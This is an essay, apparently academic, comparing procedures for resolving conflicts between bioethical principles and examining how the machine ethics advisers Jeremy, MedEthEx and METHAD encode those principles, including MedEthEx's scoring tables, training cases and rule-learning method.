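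Lexical rankings also have a problem with uncertainty. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* describes such rankings as treating one kind of reason as infinitely more important than another. Suppose a feverish, confused patient pushes away a drug that would save him, and the physician thinks there is a one per cent chance that he really means to refuse. If a one per cent chance of violating his autonomy outranks his almost certain death, she can hardly ever treat a confused patient who resists. If it doesn't, she needs a probability threshold, and to set it she must weigh the risk to autonomy against the risk to life, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

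### The antibiotic case under these three procedures

The physician in the antibiotic case has to choose between accepting the refusal and trying again, and the religious patient is the harder of the two. To apply specification to his case, she might start from "respect patients' autonomy" and "act to protect patients' lives". She could narrow the first to "respect a competent patient's autonomy by never treating him against his informed refusal", and the second to "when a patient refuses treatment, act to protect his life by trying honestly to persuade him". These are compatible, and under them she would try again. But she could also narrow the first to "respect a competent patient's autonomy by not reopening a refusal that rests on a long-held conviction", and the second to "act to protect patients' lives by offering effective treatment with one full explanation". These are compatible too,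 and under them she would accept the refusal. Both pairs seem to pass Richardson's tests.

The override conditions give her more guidance. Trying again has a fair chance of success with the fearful patient, who may change his mind after an unhurried explanation or agree to take something for his anxiety first. It has much less chance with the religious patient, who has held his belief for years. The third condition requires her to look for alternatives, and a good one is to ask him whether he is willing to talk about it again, perhaps with someone from his own faith present. If he agrees, the conversation barely infringes his autonomy. Under the remaining conditions, she should have one conversation, not five, and promise that he will receive good care whatever he decides. Accepting the refusal on the spot looks wrong by the same standard, since it gives up on his life when a less harmful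 alternative was available. If he does not wish to discuss it, however, she still faces the original conflict.

Under Veatch's ranking, her choice depends on whether another conversation would infringe the patient's autonomy. If it would, even slightly, she must accept his refusal, although the drug would almost certainly save him. If an honest conversation wouldn't infringe it at all, beneficence requires her to go back. With the fearful patient, she must decide whether his refusal is autonomous. If she decides it is not, the ranking no longer gives her an autonomy-based reason against holding him down and injecting him. A small change in how she classifies his fear can therefore change her decision from leaving him alone to treating him by force.

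All three procedures let her try again with the fearful patient if she regards his autonomy as diminished. With the religious patient, specification can support either answer. Under the override conditions, she should ask him, but they give no further guidance. Only the ranking gives a firm answer, which depends entirely on how "infringe" is defined, and Veatch's two steps do not define it.

### Gillon's "first among equals"

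In *Ethics needs principles*, Gillon (2003) favours autonomy but does not hold that it always overrides the other principles. He gives it a special place partly because he thinks no morality would be possible unless people could think and decide for themselves. He also argues that the other principles already include respect for autonomy. What counts as a benefit or a harm depends partly on the person concerned. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who expects eternal damnation from a transfusion will assess its harms differently from his surgeon. Gillon also uses himself as an example. He knows he would be healthier without bacon fat, foie gras and Stilton, but has decided to go on eating them. On justice, he thinks it is fair to take some people's resources to pay for other people's care only if the people paying have had a democratic say.

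The theologian and ethicist Alastair Campbell tested the priority of autonomy with the case of a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving transfusion although his wife and young children depend on his earnings. Gillon replies that a society which allowed doctors to treat competent adults by force would do far more harm than good, so overall beneficence, autonomy and justice all favour accepting the refusal. This is a good argument against forced transfusions, but on this reasoning the principles don't conflict once we count the effects of the whole policy, so autonomy never has to come first. The argument also has no bearing on whether a doctor should talk to the man once more.

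As a procedure, "first among equals" is very vague. It could mean that autonomy breaks ties, that it gets some extra weight, or that anyone who wants to override it has the burden of proof. Gillon doesn't specify how much weight autonomy should get, and he doesn't want everyone to give it the same weight. People in Beijing assured him that the Chinese accept the principle of autonomy but give it less weight relative to the good of the group, and he regards that as a legitimate use of the four principles. He also admits that the approach has no method for conflicts that nobody can resolve.

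Tapper and Millett (2014), in *Is Professional Ethics Grounded in General Ethical Principles?*, agree that the patient's choice should normally prevail. But they deny that a general principle of respect for autonomy can explain why, because the physician is also an autonomous person and the principle applies equally to both. The fact that the treatment happens to the patient's body is surely relevant, but it is a further premise that the principle alone does not contain.

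### Casuistry

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin worked with the commission that produced the Belmont Report. They noticed that the commissioners often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the reasons, and in the 1980s they revived casuistry as a method that starts from such agreement. In 2000, Carson Strong used casuistry to argue against specification. He complained that Richardson's newborn case was too sketchy, and replaced it with a detailed case that Richardson's norms did not clearly resolve.

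Strong's infant has trisomy 18, a chromosomal disorder, with serious heart defects and a gullet that does not reach the stomach. She has a ten per cent chance of surviving her first year, and would then have severe mental disabilities. Her parents want neither surgery nor continued feeding. DeMarco and Ford set out how Strong proceeds:

1. Identify the main values at stake and the actions open to the doctors.
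2. List the ways in which cases of this kind can differ that matter morally.
3. For each possible action, find a settled case in which that action was right.
4. Decide which settled case the new one resembles most, and do what was right there.

Strong compares the infant with trisomy 18 to two other infants with the same defect of the gullet. The first has Klinefelter's syndrome and will probably have mild physical abnormalities and an IQ 10 to 15 points lower than otherwise expected. Strong thinks the doctors should operate on this infant even if the parents object. The second has anencephaly, the absence of most of the brain, and here he thinks the doctors should follow the parents' wish to stop treatment. He concludes that the infant with trisomy 18 is closer to the second.

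DeMarco and Ford find neither case close enough. They think the settled cases add nothing to the argument, because the small chance of survival and the severity of the disability are what persuade us, and Strong could have cited those directly. They also doubt the comparison with law. A court decision binds later courts even if the judges split five to four, and lawyers on each side search for precedents the other would rather ignore. A casuist often works alone and may invent the cases. Another settled case, closer to the new one but with the opposite answer, could overturn the casuist's conclusion.

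The last point is serious, but the claim that the cases contribute nothing is too strong. Survival and disability are the right kind of reasons, but citing them does not establish how poor a prognosis must be before the parents' wishes prevail. Two settled cases place an upper and a lower limit on that threshold. The gap between the limits is very wide in Strong's pair, but more cases would narrow it. Strong holds that specification needs casuistry to decide which norm has priority, and Jonsen thinks moral judgment requires both principles and cases.

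An obvious settled case to compare with the religious patient's is that of a competent adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. The two are very similar, but the settled case establishes only that doctors may not force the treatment on him. A casuist would need other cases to decide whether doctors may keep asking him to accept it.

### In defence of balancing

DeMarco and Ford conclude that people should stop trying to avoid balancing, since both rival methods depend on it when the conflict is actually decided. They distinguish intuitive balancing, in which a person declares one value more important without giving reasons, from deliberative balancing, in which she gives reasons. If parents refuse on religious grounds a safe treatment without which their child will certainly die, she can point out that the harm could not be more serious and that the treatment is hardly a burden. Her reasons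 also show when she would decide differently, for instance if the treatment were dangerous or the benefit small, whereas a specified rule that simply excludes "neglect" hides these conditions.

Richardson called balancing "an excuse for laziness" that hides people's real reasons. He objected only to balancing across principles, and accepted it within a single principle, as when a surgeon compares the benefits and harms of an operation. DeMarco and Ford reply that the surgeon's task is no easier than balancing across principles. Before a brain operation she may have to compare death, changed behaviour, lost physical function and financial cost, which have no common scale. Their reply is convincing, because if she can do this responsibly, a difference in kind between two considerations does not by itself make balancing them irresponsible.

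They claim only that balancing lets people who disagree see what they disagree about, not that it always gives the right answer. Tomlinson could still object that such reasons leave open how grave a harm must be to outweigh a parent's authority. But a physician who writes down such reasons commits himself to them. If he went back to one patient three times because the drug was almost certain to work and talking took little effort, a colleague can ask why he did not go back to the next patient, when both were true of him too. DeMarco and Ford add that doctors should admit when a decision is close. The patient's own wish may then settle it, even if there is some doubt about his capacity to decide.

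### Can anyone finish specifying?

A more radical objection to specification is that morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules in nonmoral terms can capture which acts are right. Furlan defends this view with an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. Telling a patient his diagnosis normally respects his autonomy, but it violates his autonomy if he has asked not to know. We could add a clause for patients who have asked not to know, but that clause would need its own exceptions, such as for a patient who asked while he was delirious or before a treatment existed.

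The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Other facts about a case can change whether, and how strongly, a consideration counts.
2. There may be infinitely many such facts and combinations of facts.
3. No finite rule can provide for infinitely many combinations.
4. So nobody can complete the specification of a principle.

The third step is doubtful, because a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as "even numbers are divisible by two" does. Furlan's conclusion follows only if the exceptions are irregular as well as endless. He can appeal to John McDowell, who held that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". That claim matches most people's experience of codes, but it is not a proof.

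Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that if no pattern connected the moral features of acts with their ordinary features, we could not apply the word "right" to new cases, as we obviously can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out a similar argument that unless good moral judgment is magic, it must rest on at least implicit knowledge of regularities. Furlan's best answer is that a pattern exists but nobody can state it. That is still a problem for Richardson, since a specifier has to write the norm down, but it is less of a problem for a method that learns from examples, which doesn't need anyone to state the pattern.

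Furlan also objects that specifying everything would be impractical. The result would resemble the American tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages, and every clash between two rules would call for a third. A physician who wanted to check a computer's advice would have to find the rule behind it and understand why it was there, even if the computer could easily store all the rules. Someone would also have to judge whether a word like "neglect" fits the facts. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that rules never remove the need for such judgments.

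Partial specification is still useful. Rules about informed consent settle many ordinary cases, and Beauchamp and Childress accept that specification has to stop somewhere and that some dilemmas may be permanent. The objection counts against Richardson's hope that, once norms are specific enough, inspecting them will usually be enough to show what should be done.

### What a programmer would still have to supply

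A programmer building one of these proposals into a medical ethics adviser would first have to decide what kind of thing a principle is. In *Moral Principles*, Knoks uses formal logic to model two possibilities. A principle may have built-in exceptions, or it may count for or against an action without settling what to do. Specification and lexical rankings suit the first kind, and balancing suits the second, but the programmer would need a good deal more than either model provides.

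- For specification, the programmer would need the clauses themselves, a way to choose between rival clauses that are equally coherent, and some instruction for cases that nobody foresaw.
- Most of the override conditions would become questions to the physician, such as how likely the act is to succeed and what the alternatives are. The program would need some order of moral preference among those alternatives, and for the first condition it would need the weights of the principles.
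- Veatch's ranking is the easiest to write as code. The programmer would still have to define when an act infringes autonomy, set a threshold for uncertain cases, and find a way to balance the principles inside each group.
- Gillon's preference for autonomy would require a number, or at least a decision about whether autonomy gets extra weight or only breaks ties. A hospital in Beijing might want a different one from a hospital in London.
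- Casuistry would require a library of cases with agreed answers, a list of the features that matter, and a measure of similarity that says how much each feature counts.
- Deliberative balancing would require a scale for every consideration and a rule for how much of one makes up for a given amount of another. DeMarco and Ford expect the person deciding to argue for that afresh in each case, whereas a program must have it, or some way of working it out, before the patient arrives.

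## Why did the builders of medical advisers choose principlism, and what did they leave out?

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen were the first team to build a medical ethics adviser. They began with utilitarianism, which already includes a method for calculating the right action. Their 2006 paper, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, gives three reasons for trying to make ethics computable. They wanted to keep increasingly independent machines from doing harm, to make ethical theory more precise, and to find a decision procedure for theories with several competing duties. The third reason eventually led them to principlism.

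### Jeremy

Their program Jeremy follows Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. For each action and each person, the user rates the pleasure on a five-level scale from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), then rates its likelihood as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

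Suppose a nurse must decide whether to let a patient's brother visit after hours. The visit would very likely give the patient great pleasure and would be somewhat likely to annoy the man in the next bed a little. Refusing would very likely disappoint the patient a little and would not affect the neighbour.

- Allow the visit: (2 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.5) = 1.1
- Refuse it: (−1 × 0.8) + 0 = −0.8

Jeremy would recommend allowing the visit.

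The team thought that an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than people do, because it would calculate strictly and impartially and consider every possible action. But the user supplies all the numbers and may favour some people over others. The scale is also very coarse. If an action is very likely to mildly amuse three people and very likely to leave a fourth in agony, its total is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8, so Jeremy would rank it above doing nothing. Bentham need not accept this ranking, since agony can be far more than twice as bad as mild amusement is good.

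### Four tests for a theory

The team's own objection was to the theory rather than the scale. They held that a good theory of right action should pass four tests:

- **Consistency:** it never implies that the same action in the same circumstances is both right and wrong.
- **Completeness:** it gives an answer in any ethical dilemma.
- **Practicality:** people can follow it.
- **Agreement with intuition:** its answers match the intuitions of expert ethicists.

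They think Bentham's theory is consistent and complete and can be made practical, but that it fails the last test because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists think is wrong.

Anderson and colleagues turned to Ross because his list of seven duties seemed to combine the best parts of several theories. They traced fidelity, reparation, gratitude and justice to Kant, beneficence and nonmaleficence to utilitarianism, and self-improvement to egoism. Clouser and Gert had traced principlism to different theories in a very similar way, but to argue that it was incoherent. Anderson and colleagues saw the mixture as a strength because they thought no single absolute duty did justice to the complexity of moral decisions.

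The builders thought that Ross's theory, without a decision procedure, could fail all four tests. One duty might favour an action that another opposes, which they took to make the theory inconsistent. The theory would then give no single answer, so it would be incomplete and impractical. People could also rationalise whatever they wanted to do by calling whichever duty supported it the most important, which might lead to actions that any expert would reject.

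Critics have called principlism inconsistent and incomplete. They are right that it is incomplete, but it is not inconsistent, because two prima facie duties can oppose each other without contradiction. Incompleteness matters more for a machine than for a person, because a programmer cannot simply instruct a machine to use its intuition.

Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give an everyday example of conflicting duties. You have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend whose car has broken down asks for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to help your parents, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to help either. Some people will have no intuition about which duty is strongest, others will disagree, and many will stress whichever duty suits them.

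### The missing procedure as an attraction

The team concluded that the ideal theory would have several prima facie duties, like Ross's, and a procedure for deciding between them. They chose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* to test their method of finding such a procedure. They considered the book suitable because it has only four duties, covers a limited domain, and lacks a decision procedure. Critics of principlism had presented the lack of a decision procedure as a reason to abandon the approach. Anderson and Anderson write that the possibility of computers helping with this problem was "a major reason" why the team's ethicist became interested in machine ethics.

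The builders hoped that a program could learn the procedure from cases on which ethicists already agreed. Researchers would then test the learned rule on further cases and correct it, as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. The builders did not want a strict ranking of the duties, although one would have been much easier to program. In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics partly because their fixed order makes the top law absolute. She agrees with Ross that a stronger duty can override any other.

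The team gave five reasons for choosing medicine and principlism:

1. Four duties are easier to manage than Ross's seven.
2. One member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics.
3. Health workers are likely to know whether a case involves a particular duty, and how strongly.
4. Biomedical ethicists agree about the right action more often than ethicists in other applied fields.
5. Medicine has a pressing need for ethical advice, because research creates new dilemmas and an ageing population faces more decisions about the end of life.

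Only the first reason concerns the principles themselves, and it is just that there are few of them. The team did not argue that these four principles are the right ones, or that promises and gratitude matter less in a hospital than elsewhere. That seems acceptable for a first experiment, since a program that failed with four duties would hardly have succeeded with seven.

The fourth reason matters most, because a program can learn from agreed answers only if they exist. Anderson and Anderson explain that doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital ethics boards had urgent cases to settle, and that long discussion of them had produced a consensus. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson describes the dilemma they chose as one "where the ethics is clear". This limits what such a program can be used for. The Andersons accept the limit and say that we should probably not let machines act where ethicists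 have reached no consensus. They also treat completeness, one of the four tests, as a goal rather than something to expect now.

The team also had practical reasons for building an adviser before a machine that acts by itself. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a few kinds of situation, its users can supply the facts, and the public will probably accept it more easily. It can also leave a dilemma to the user when experts disagree. The team built MedEthEx, which advises a health worker whether to accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

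### METHAD and the usefulness of a checklist

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, chose principlism for a different reason. They wanted their program, METHAD, which recommends for or against a proposed medical intervention, to handle many kinds of dilemma. They first considered the three main families of ethical theory, which judge actions by their consequences, by their conformity to norms, or by the character they express. Centuries of argument have not settled which is right, and clinical ethicists cannot reopen the debate every day. The team also thought these theories lacked the tools for deciding actual cases.

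That left the approaches that ethicists had developed for medicine, including casuistry, feminist ethics, narrative ethics and principlism. Meier and colleagues chose principlism because it offers decision factors that are common to many types of case and that a programmer can translate into machine-readable values. They added that many authors regard it as the most influential method in bioethics. Meier and Hein (2023) restated the choice in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* but gave only the first reason.

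Clouser and Gert criticised the principles as checklists, but a checklist is very useful to someone designing an input form. METHAD's form has twenty questions, most grouped by principle, and the same questions apply to a child with leukaemia and to an old man whose advance directive is vague. It is hard to imagine a comparable form for narrative ethics.

Still, this is a reason of convenience, and it would apply equally well to a bad theory with a short list of measurable factors. The team seem aware of this, since they count the choice of principlism among METHAD's limitations. They say casuistry, narrative ethics or feminist ethics will suit some problems better, and that people should use METHAD only where they already think the principles are appropriate guidance.

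### What the programs did not take from the book

Both teams took the list of principles from Beauchamp and Childress but left out most of what the book offers for applying them.

One thing the builders left out was specified rules, such as the rule that doctors should follow a clear and relevant advance directive. MedEthEx has no such rules except the one it learned. METHAD comes closer, because its questions follow the order in which doctors usually establish what a patient wants. Doctors ask the patient first, then look for an advance directive, and then turn to a surrogate, who decides on the patient's behalf. But instead of programming this order as fixed rules, METHAD's builders expected the algorithm to learn how much weight to give each source. For instance, it would give a directive more weight the better it fit the situation.

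The advisers also leave out the conditions for overriding a principle. This is a serious loss, because in the antibiotic case these conditions helped the physician more than anything else in the book. They led her to ask the religious patient whether he was willing to talk again. MedEthEx compares only two actions, accepting the refusal and trying again, so she could not enter asking him this as a third option. She also could not distinguish one further conversation from five. METHAD evaluates one intervention at a time, so a doctor could enter an alternative treatment as a separate case, but she would have to think of it herself.

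Both programs also lack an account of good character. Anderson and colleagues wanted a theory about actions because, they said, other approaches do not clearly specify what to do. But in Beauchamp's account, weighing the principles well depends on good character. The omission may not matter much for an adviser, because the person who makes the decision still has a character, but it would matter more if hospitals let the program decide.

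Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that METHAD gives too little room to character and duty. They prefer their own model, which evaluates the agent, the deed and the consequences separately and scores the agent from −2 to +2. Their example is a robot searching a collapsed building for survivors, and under "agent" they list the question of whether a particular person is more worthy of saving. Beauchamp and Childress were concerned with the doctor's character, whereas scoring the victims' character is a way of distributing rescue by merit, which belongs under justice.

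### Why both teams left out justice

MedEthEx omits justice because its dilemma, like the antibiotic case, involves no competition for a scarce treatment. Anderson and colleagues planned to add justice later and see how far bioethicists agreed about it. They knew ethicists in other fields disagreed about what is just, but thought bioethicists might not.

METHAD's authors concluded sixteen years later that there was no such agreement. The principle requires a fair distribution of medical resources, and they found four main types of theory about what is fair. The last free bed in an intensive care unit gives a rough idea of how these differ:

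- Libertarian theories stress individual freedom and choice, so the bed might go to whoever has paid for it or insured themselves.
- Communitarian theories are concerned with the welfare of the group, which might favour a nurse whom the town badly needs.
- Egalitarian theories stress equal access, which might mean a lottery.
- Utilitarian theories aim at the most well-being for the most people, which might favour the patient with the most healthy years to gain.

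Health systems differ in the same way. Meier and colleagues contrast the British National Health Service, which makes care available to everyone and allocates it partly by quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by their quality), with the United States, where people have traditionally been responsible for protecting their own health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries issued noticeably different guidelines for allocating intensive care beds. Even people who agreed on a theory could calculate fairness in many ways.

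The team chose principlism partly to avoid deciding between the major ethical theories. They acknowledge that a similar conflict reappeared within the principle of justice. They left justice out to avoid building one country's political assumptions into the program, and they tell users to settle questions such as whether a treatment is too expensive.

The other three principles also conceal disagreements, for example about what makes a life good. METHAD's designers addressed this by letting users choose a suitable questionnaire and, where possible, letting patients state their own preferences. They could have treated justice in a similar way. They say users can add and change the concepts in METHAD's network to suit regional and legal differences, so a hospital could presumably add its own policy for allocating beds. The training cases would not help much, because the team took them from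 published collections rather than their own hospital to reduce regional influences, but a written policy does not need to be learned from cases. Disagreement about justice therefore rules out using a single account in every hospital, but a hospital could still use its own.

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, call the omission of justice a missed opportunity. They argue that developers cannot avoid justice, because social, political and historical circumstances are bound up with the other factors in an ethical judgment. This is plausible. METHAD's users enter how much a treatment is likely to improve the patient's life. An operation may do less for a patient who has nobody at home to look after her and cannot pay for aftercare. A doctor who enters the realistic figure would then be counting her poverty as a medical reason against operating, and a program with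 no concept of justice cannot flag this.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues go further and call any algorithm that ignores justice unethical. That seems too harsh for an adviser whose makers state openly what it omits. Their own example of justice in software concerns procedural justice, the fairness of the way people reach a decision. They are helping to develop a system that assists committees in deciding who may use genetic data. Every applicant fills in the same form, the system compares the request with machine-readable terms of consent, and a refused applicant can appeal. METHAD's builders also care about procedural justice, which is partly why they chose a type of model that users can inspect and alter. But a fair procedure for applying terms that somebody has already settled does not determine who should get the last bed.

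### Advice for one patient at a time

Häyry (2022), in *Roles of Justice in Bioethics*, identifies three main tasks that bioethicists have given to justice since the late 1970s: preventing discrimination in research, setting priorities in medical practice, and redistribution in healthcare. An adviser that leaves out justice cannot help with any of these, but it can still address many questions that come up at the bedside, such as whether to accept a patient's refusal, whether a treatment will do more good than harm, or how far to trust a relative's account of what an unconscious patient would want. Meier and colleagues say distributive justice has little relevance in most discussions of individual cases.

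The exceptions can be hard to recognise. Nine of METHAD's 69 training cases concern patients who request futile treatment or doctors who provide it. When a family wants to keep a dying man on a ventilator, the treatment may do him little good or harm, and the strongest reason to stop may be that someone else needs the machine. METHAD's users cannot enter that reason. And if an ethics committee had stopped treatment in a training case partly because beds were scarce, the algorithm could learn that a treatment's small benefit is enough reason to stop it, even when beds are plentiful. Meier and colleagues make the general point that when designers leave out a factor that influenced a decision, the algorithm wrongly attributes the decision to the factors they included.

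Coin and Dubljević think METHAD counts outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms. They also suspect that leaving out justice makes it more likely to recommend treatment. This suspicion is reasonable for scarce treatments, since the needs of other patients are usually a reason not to treat. But justice can also be a reason to treat, for example when a hospital has been turning away patients who are poor or disabled, so leaving it out does not always favour treatment.

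METHAD rates an intervention for one patient at a time, from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), without comparing that patient with others. If a doctor had one bed for two patients and gave it to the one who scored 0.8 rather than the one who scored 0.7, she would be distributing beds by a mixture of expected benefit and the patients' own wishes, which nobody has defended as a theory of justice.

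Jeremy, for all its faults, counted other people, including the annoyed man in the next bed in the nurse's calculation. MedEthEx and METHAD consider only the patient. If a patient refused treatment for an infectious disease, the doctor could not enter the danger to the patient's family, although that danger is as much a matter of harm as of fairness.

This restriction fits badly with one use that METHAD's builders suggest for advisory algorithms. They think the algorithms could be especially valuable in overwhelming emergencies, when doctors face more moral decisions than they can handle. Beds, machines and staff are usually scarce in such emergencies, and the hardest decisions are about which patients to treat first. Stroud and Sharp (2026), in *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, report that hospitals and clinics already use AI agents to support triage, the sorting of patients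 by urgency. METHAD could advise on whether each of forty casualties would benefit from surgery, but a surgeon with two operating theatres would still have to decide whom to operate on first.

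## How did MedEthEx turn the principles into a decision rule?

MedEthEx advises only on whether a health worker should accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change his mind, so it never has to choose between patients. Anderson and colleagues think this dilemma arises partly because the worker may have doubts about why the patient is refusing.

MedEthEx asks the user questions about the case. It uses the answers to score each of the two actions on three duties: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. It then subtracts one action's scores from the other's and checks the results against a decision rule it learned from cases that ethicists had already judged.

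### From questions to scores

Scores run from −2, a serious violation of a duty, to +2, the greatest satisfaction of it. Each score combines the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people it affects, which are factors the team kept from Bentham. In this dilemma the scores have the following meanings:

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
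| +2 | The action will probably prevent severe harm | It will probably make the patient's life much better | The health worker accepts a refusal she believes is fully autonomous |
| +1 | It will probably prevent some harm | It will probably make his life somewhat better | She accepts a refusal she believes is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | It will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will probably make his life better | Not used |
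| −1 | It will probably lead to some avoidable harm | The other action would probably have made his life somewhat better | She tries again to change his mind |
| −2 | It will probably lead to severe avoidable harm | The other action would probably have made his life much better | Not used |

On the first two duties, the two actions get opposite scores. If trying again would probably prevent severe harm (+2), accepting the refusal will probably lead to it (−2). The team counts a health worker's failure to prevent harm as a violation of nonmaleficence, although Beauchamp and Childress would treat it as a failure of beneficence.

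Autonomy has only three possible scores. It is always at stake when a patient has refused treatment, which rules out 0. A score of −2 would mean forcing the treatment on the patient, which is not one of the program's options.

A patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous if it meets three requirements. The patient must sufficiently understand his condition and what will probably happen without the treatment. He must be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money. He must also be sufficiently free of inner constraints, which include pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values that will probably change over time.

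So a competent patient can make a decision that is not fully autonomous. MedEthEx depends on this possibility, because otherwise it would always advise accepting a competent patient's refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* calls it an open question whether a competent decision is an autonomous one. It adds that philosophical theories of autonomy tend to be so demanding that far too many decisions fail them. MedEthEx's conditions could also rule out too many decisions, since many hospital patients are in pain or on strong medication. Whether they do depends largely on how the health worker understands the word "sufficiently".

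The user does not need to know the scoring scale, because the team built a branching series of questions for each duty, using what ethicists know about the dilemma. Each answer leads to another question, a score, or a request for more information. For autonomy, the series might begin by asking whether the patient understands what will probably happen without the treatment. If he doesn't, accepting his refusal scores +1. If he does, the next questions would be about outside pressure and then about fear, pain and medication, and accepting his refusal would score +2 only if none of these had much influence on him.

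### Why there are eighteen cases

Three facts about a case determine all six scores: whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, how much harm the treatment could prevent (none, moderate or severe), and how much it could improve the patient's life (not at all, moderately or greatly). That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible cases. MedEthEx treats two patients with different illnesses as the same case if these three facts are the same.

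The team trained the program on four of the 18 cases. In the first, the religious patient refuses the antibiotic. The team holds that the health worker must accept his refusal, even if she disagrees, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

In the second case, a patient has a virus that has to run its course. He refuses a medicine that could only relieve some of the symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. This means his decision is not fully autonomous, but the doctor should accept it because the medicine would do him so little good.

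The third patient has incurable cancer. More chemotherapy would give him a few extra months, relatively free of pain. He refuses it because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. The doctor should try again to change his mind, since he will otherwise die sooner and might later wish he had had the extra time.

The fourth patient has a very large benign growth on his face. People have rejected him repeatedly, his career and social life have suffered, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. He refuses simple and safe cosmetic surgery. His doctor is convinced that the refusal comes from depression caused by the growth, and that the operation could transform his life. Here too, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind.

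The table gives the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column gives the duty differences, which are the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Training case | Trying again | Accepting | Right action | Duty differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic, religious belief | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Medicine for a virus, false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
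| 3. Chemotherapy, denial | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Facial surgery, depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The difference is positive when the duty favours the right action and negative when it favours the wrong one. In the first case, nonmaleficence and beneficence favour trying again as strongly as the scale allows, but respect for autonomy overrides them.

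Cases 2 and 4 show why the program needs degrees of satisfaction and violation. If it recorded only whether an action satisfies or violates a duty, the man with the virus and the man with the growth would have identical entries, even though the doctor should accept one man's refusal and challenge the other's.

### Whose judgments the program learned

Anderson and colleagues took the right answers from two sources. One was the team's ethicist, Susan Anderson, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus. The other was the work of the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who discuss similar cases in *Deciding for Others* (1990), a book about making medical decisions for people who cannot make their own. The team assumed that bioethicists in general would agree with these answers.

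Buchanan and Brock addressed a different question from MedEthEx, namely when a patient is competent to make a decision that others must respect, and when someone else should decide instead. Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, a course handout on the book, explains that they justify attending to competence by two values, the patient's well-being and his self-determination, and it equates these with beneficence and autonomy. Setting the standard of competence too low fails to protect some patients from their own bad choices, while setting it too high takes decisions away from people who are able to make them.

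They answer that the standard should depend on what the patient stands to lose or gain by his choice. An otherwise healthy person needs very little competence to consent to a low-risk procedure that will save his life, but he needs the highest level to refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a cookery student whose omelettes succeed nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether a failure means losing a nice breakfast or a place at chef school, but it may be fair to demand more skill when she has more to lose.

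The training cases follow a similar pattern. The man with the virus and the man with the growth have the same autonomy scores, and neither will be harmed, by the program's definition, if he goes untreated. The man with the growth has much more to gain from treatment, so his doctor should question a refusal she would otherwise accept. But MedEthEx applies this pattern only to refusals that are not fully autonomous. It assumes the patient is competent and treats a fully autonomous refusal as final, however much he stands to lose.

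Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, object that Buchanan and Brock's view of competence allows a patient to be competent to consent to a treatment but not competent to refuse it. They think competence belongs to the person, not to the decision, and that a patient's refusal can be irrational enough to justify overruling him. They describe a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy. He wants to live, and he knows that the treatment has at least a 60 to 70 per cent chance of curing him and that without it he has a 20 to 30 per cent risk of dying. He calls his fear of the treatment stupid, but he cannot bring himself to sign the form. Culver and Gert consider him competent and would treat him despite his refusal.

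This is a serious disagreement about when doctors may force treatment on someone, but it probably makes little difference to MedEthEx. The program would class the man's fear as an inner constraint and advise trying again to persuade him, and philosophers who would treat him against his will are unlikely to object to that.

### How the program learns

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical conditions. The program receives examples of a relation, in this case "this action is preferable to that one", each labelled true or false. The true examples are the right answers to the four cases, and the team made four false ones by swapping the two actions in each case. The program starts from the most general assumption, that every action is preferable to every other, which covers all eight examples. It then takes a true example and raises the minimum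 duty differences until no false example meets them, which gives it one condition. If some true examples don't meet that condition, it creates another for one of them, and it stops when every true example meets at least one condition and no false example meets any.

Anderson and colleagues chose this method because they did not know in advance how the duties were related, for example whether they formed any sort of order, and logical conditions can express many kinds of relation. Logical conditions also let a computer check that the rule is consistent across all the cases. The team thought the obvious alternative, multiplying each duty by a fixed weight and adding up the results, could not capture the relations between the duties.

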